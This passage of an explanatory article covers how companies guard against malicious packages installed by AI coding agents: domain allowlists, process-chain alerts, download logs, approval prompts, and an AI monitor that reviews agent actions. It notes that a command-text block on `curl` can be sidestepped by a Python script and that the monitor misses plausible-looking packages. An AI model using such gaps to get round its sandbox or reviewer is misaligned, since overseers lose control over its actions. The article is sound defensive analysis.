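Anthropic's cloud sessions can limit network access to specific domains or turn it off. On a laptop, users can block commands such as `curl` in Claude Code's settings, but Anthropic notes that such a rule matches only the command's text. A Python script could still contact a server that the rule stops `curl` from reaching. The network limits in Claude Code's sandbox apply however the agent writes the command.

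For build servers, GitHub is testing a firewall for its Actions service, which many companies use to build software. The test version records all outgoing connections, and GitHub plans to add blocking later.

Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed addresses, and a new tool may fail until its address is added. Broad entries also leave gaps. An agent may need GitHub, but anyone can open an account there. The security company UpGuard (2026) notes that attackers have used GitHub to distribute malware. Attackers can also send stolen files out through it.

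### Alerts and download logs

The process chain that Hertz's test packages sent back is also useful to the company that owns the machine. Security software on laptops and servers commonly records which program started which. On Windows, Microsoft's free tool Sysmon can do this.

The scripts in the Clerk package used `curl` to contact their server. If Claude Code had started the install, the chain might have looked like this:

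terminal → shell → claude → shell → npm → shell → curl

A company could set an alert for when a program started by npm or pip contacts an address outside an approved list. The alert would be more urgent if a coding agent had run the install, because a person may never have seen the command.

Such alerts cause some false alarms, since legitimate install scripts also download files. They also miss malware that waits until the application runs, because the package manager is no longer in the process chain. Software outside a container may need special support to detect an install inside it. Above all, an alert may come only after the package has sent the data, so it can speed up the response but may not prevent the theft.

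A record of downloads helps a company find out who else has the package. Jurković's server connects each download to an employee's account, a service's access token or the company's build servers, so one search finds everyone who fetched a given version. If a company also gave agents their own tokens, it could tell which downloads came from agents without reconstructing process chains.

### Asking a person each time

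A person who reviews every install could catch packages that all the automatic rules miss, but people get tired of being asked, and the agent's settings make it easy to turn off the prompts.

UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects and published the results in January 2026. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them without further prompts. The rule has to be fairly broad to be useful, so someone who has approved several downloads with `curl` may end up allowing `curl` to contact any address.

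| Rule in the settings file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Run `rm`, which deletes files, on anything | 22.2% |
| Run `curl` with any address | 21.3% |
| Send code to a shared repository with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program with Node | 14.4% |
| Block at least one action | 1.1% |

A developer who allows both `curl` and Python has already given permission to download and run a program from any website, including a setup script from a lapsed domain.

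The numbers need some caution because the sample includes only developers who published these files, which are normally kept private, and many of the projects may be hobbies. UpGuard doesn't report how many files allowed `npm install` or `pip install`. The files also don't show whether people allowed commands deliberately or because they were tired of the prompts.

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison says he gets "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible, although the risks worry him deeply. Better-designed approval prompts wouldn't change that trade-off much, because the value comes from not having to answer them.

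Anthropic has since moved most of these decisions away from the user. By late November 2026, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started by default in auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Fatigue doesn't affect this model, but it has the same problem as a human reviewer, because `npm install acme-charts` looks harmless and matches Acme's documentation. Anthropic's security documentation doesn't mention checking a package's age or publisher.

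Companies can turn auto mode off, but that would bring back all the prompts. A better option is to keep it and add a rule that requires a prompt before every install, because such rules still apply in auto mode. The prompt would be more useful if it appeared only for packages the company had never used and showed the publisher, the date of the first release and the number of downloads. The age and the download count were enough for the engineer at Softjourn to reject an invented package.

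An internal registry could let agents install approved packages without asking and send requests for anything else to a person. The six refusals a day at Jurković's company suggest that the number of requests could be manageable. But the refusals he examined were for new versions of familiar tools, and a company that starts many new projects would probably have more requests. Someone other than the developer waiting on the agent should review each request, since that developer has the most reason to approve it quickly.
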